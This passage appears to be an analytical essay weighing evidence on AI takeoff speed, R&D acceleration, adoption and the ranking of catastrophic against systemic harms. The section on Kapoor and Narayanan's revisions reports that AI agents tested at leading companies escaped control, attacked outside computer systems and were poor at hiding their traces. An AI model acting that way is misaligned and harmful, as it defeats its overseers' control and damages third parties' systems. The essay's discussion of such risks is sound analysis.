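METR measures the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time, where length means how long the tasks take skilled people. According to figures cited by the philosopher Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The faster rate is an 8- to 16-fold increase a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

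The most important new evidence on takeoff is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

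The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Benchmarks also contain mostly tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

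A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
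2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

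AI research can speed up while the catastrophic risk from current models remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low catastrophic risk. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

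### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

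These forecasts changed quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' forecasts had barely moved. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup they now infer from METR's estimate.

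Forecasters can't offer a dependable date if they revise their forecasts so much mainly because of one report whose evidence is mostly secret. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary. But the surprise is also evidence against confident predictions that progress would stay slow. METR's figure may be too high, but it is the best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

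In a Substack note from September 2026, before METR's assessment, Narayanan explained why an AI that can do every research task might not cause a takeoff. Automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, because people still have to handle the parts between tasks that nobody can specify precisely. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Researchers who all rely on similar models may also converge on similar ideas, so the field may make less progress even though each researcher produces more.

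A human bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up research, but the speed-up can still be large. If AI instantly does the 90% of a project that consists of well-defined tasks, and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the project takes a tenth of the time, which matches the speed-up Cotra estimates. METR's finding is also evidence against the gap Narayanan sees between automation and faster progress, at least on benchmarks. It doesn't show that AI can build its successors without people, a development Narayanan agrees could break human control.

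### Evidence on adoption and productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption rests partly on about 50 uses of algorithms to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most use decades-old statistical methods, because people are slow to trust complicated models in high-stakes work. The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine the pace. Doctors can consult a chatbot today, even though their hospital may take years to buy a prediction tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

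The group also disputes the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to safety, which limited how fast companies could test the cars. The group replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the real obstacle was that AI learned inefficiently from data, and this could improve. That is a good reply about learning to drive, but even a very fast learner would need to drive many miles to show that it rarely kills anyone.

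Counting users can exaggerate how much work AI does. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited Derek Thompson's observations that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

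Evidence on individual productivity has changed faster. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that newer models speed programmers up, but that METR's trial method had become unreliable. Better evidence on programmers wouldn't show how much the whole economy gains, because a firm may struggle to review, sell or use the extra code.

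Spending on AI has grown much faster than measured productivity. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had since slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. That is still nearly 4.7-fold a year. Revenue shows that customers want AI, but they may be paying for experiments that never make them more productive.

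The two camps are partly measuring different things. How quickly ordinary firms adopt AI matters most for inequality, and that adoption still looks slow. Misalignment and the power of AI companies depend more on how those companies use their own models, which they are adopting quickly. So the evidence at the end of 2026 best fits fast progress with slow adoption by ordinary firms. It doesn't show whether a fast takeoff will follow.

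### What Kapoor and Narayanan have revised

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed their framework in September 2026, after AI agents being tested at leading companies escaped control and attacked outside computer systems earlier that year. They said they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, before wide deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how fast it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

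All three corrections affect the ranking. The original 2025 argument depended on people having time to catch faults between development and deployment, but some of the danger comes before deployment. If companies skip basic precautions, the defences around a model are also weaker than assumed. An AI that is mediocre at most jobs, and so changes the economy slowly, could still be excellent at breaking into computers.

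Kapoor and Narayanan think many of their distinctive claims have held up, especially the claim that dangerous behaviour develops gradually enough for people to see it coming. The public learned of the agents' behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence that warnings can come before a disaster, though a system that hid its traces well might never have been discovered.

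A warning helps only if institutions respond in time. Suppose the first alarming incident occurs when AI can complete tasks a sixteenth as long as a catastrophic attack would require. Task length must then double four times to reach that level, which takes 28 months if it doubles every seven months but only 14 if it doubles every three and a half. The EU recently postponed its rules for AI recruitment tools by 16 months, which is longer than the entire gap at the faster rate. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous change, but it expects the slope to be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

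### Spreading belief over the three futures

People can plan for more than one future. Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon and transform the world almost at once. He argues that none of the sceptics' reasons is decisive, so they must allow that they might be wrong, and that this possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". He thinks their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction.

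Once we allow for error, the ranking again depends on the probability of catastrophe. The following numbers are invented. They measure losses in life-equivalents and assume that a catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people now alive and that effort is equally effective against both kinds of harm.

| Future | Loss from systemic harm | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
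| Slow progress, slow adoption | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8 million |
| Fast progress, slow adoption | 30 million | 0.2% | 16 million |
| Fast takeoff | 400 million | 10% | 820 million |

Systemic harm ranks first in both futures with slow adoption. But someone who gives those futures probabilities of 70% and 25%, and a fast takeoff 5%, should expect to lose about 35 million life-equivalents to systemic harm and 46 million to catastrophe. If the ratio between the two slow-adoption futures stays the same, catastrophe ranks first once the chance of a fast takeoff passes about 2.4%. On these numbers, even someone who is 97% sure that no fast takeoff will happen should rank catastrophe first.

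The result depends heavily on how bad concentrated power would be. The table assumes that a fast takeoff does social damage worth about 5% of the value of everyone's life. If entrenched rulers made life 10% worse instead, systemic harm would match catastrophe under a fast takeoff and exceed it in the other two futures. It would then rank first for anyone who wasn't certain of a fast takeoff. But anyone who defended the ranking this way would have to give up the idea that AI is a normal technology, because most of the systemic loss would come from a future in which it isn't.

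Timing can also be a reason to prioritise preparing for the fastest AI progress. If progress is slow, governments can still correct a neglected problem in 2035, but if takeoff came in 2027, people would have to rely on the precautions they had already taken. But a short deadline may also mean that extra effort achieves very little. That makes some quick measures, such as better security at AI companies, more attractive than a twenty-year research programme.

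Past forecasts are a reason for caution about predictions of both social and catastrophic harms. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of AI's technical progress up to 2026 as "eerily accurate", but his predictions of its social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as he has conceded. They add that widely expected election manipulation by AI had not materialised, while most observers did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots did to some people. If social effects are harder to predict than new abilities, a ranking based on future inequality or distrust is no more reliable than one based on future misalignment.

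### Common ground between the camps

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on several points, according to a joint list that the two sides published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. Both hold that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure, and that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself out of public view, would be bad. The two sides therefore largely accept that the ranking depends on AI remaining a normal technology, but they disagree about how soon that might change.

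The two camps also agree on some policies, such as transparency rules and outside audits, though Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May 2026 that even these had led to no concrete federal action. Both camps now see danger in AI that improves itself without people. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan doesn't call for a pause, but thinks such self-improvement is probably more important and practical to regulate than the amount of computing power a company uses.

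Keeping people involved in AI research would protect against misalignment and make it harder for a few executives to gain power in secret. But a rule against fully automating that research would restrict companies before any harm had occurred, which is one of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan say require stronger justification. Supporters of such a rule have to think that the danger is likely enough, or the rule's drawbacks small enough, to provide that justification.
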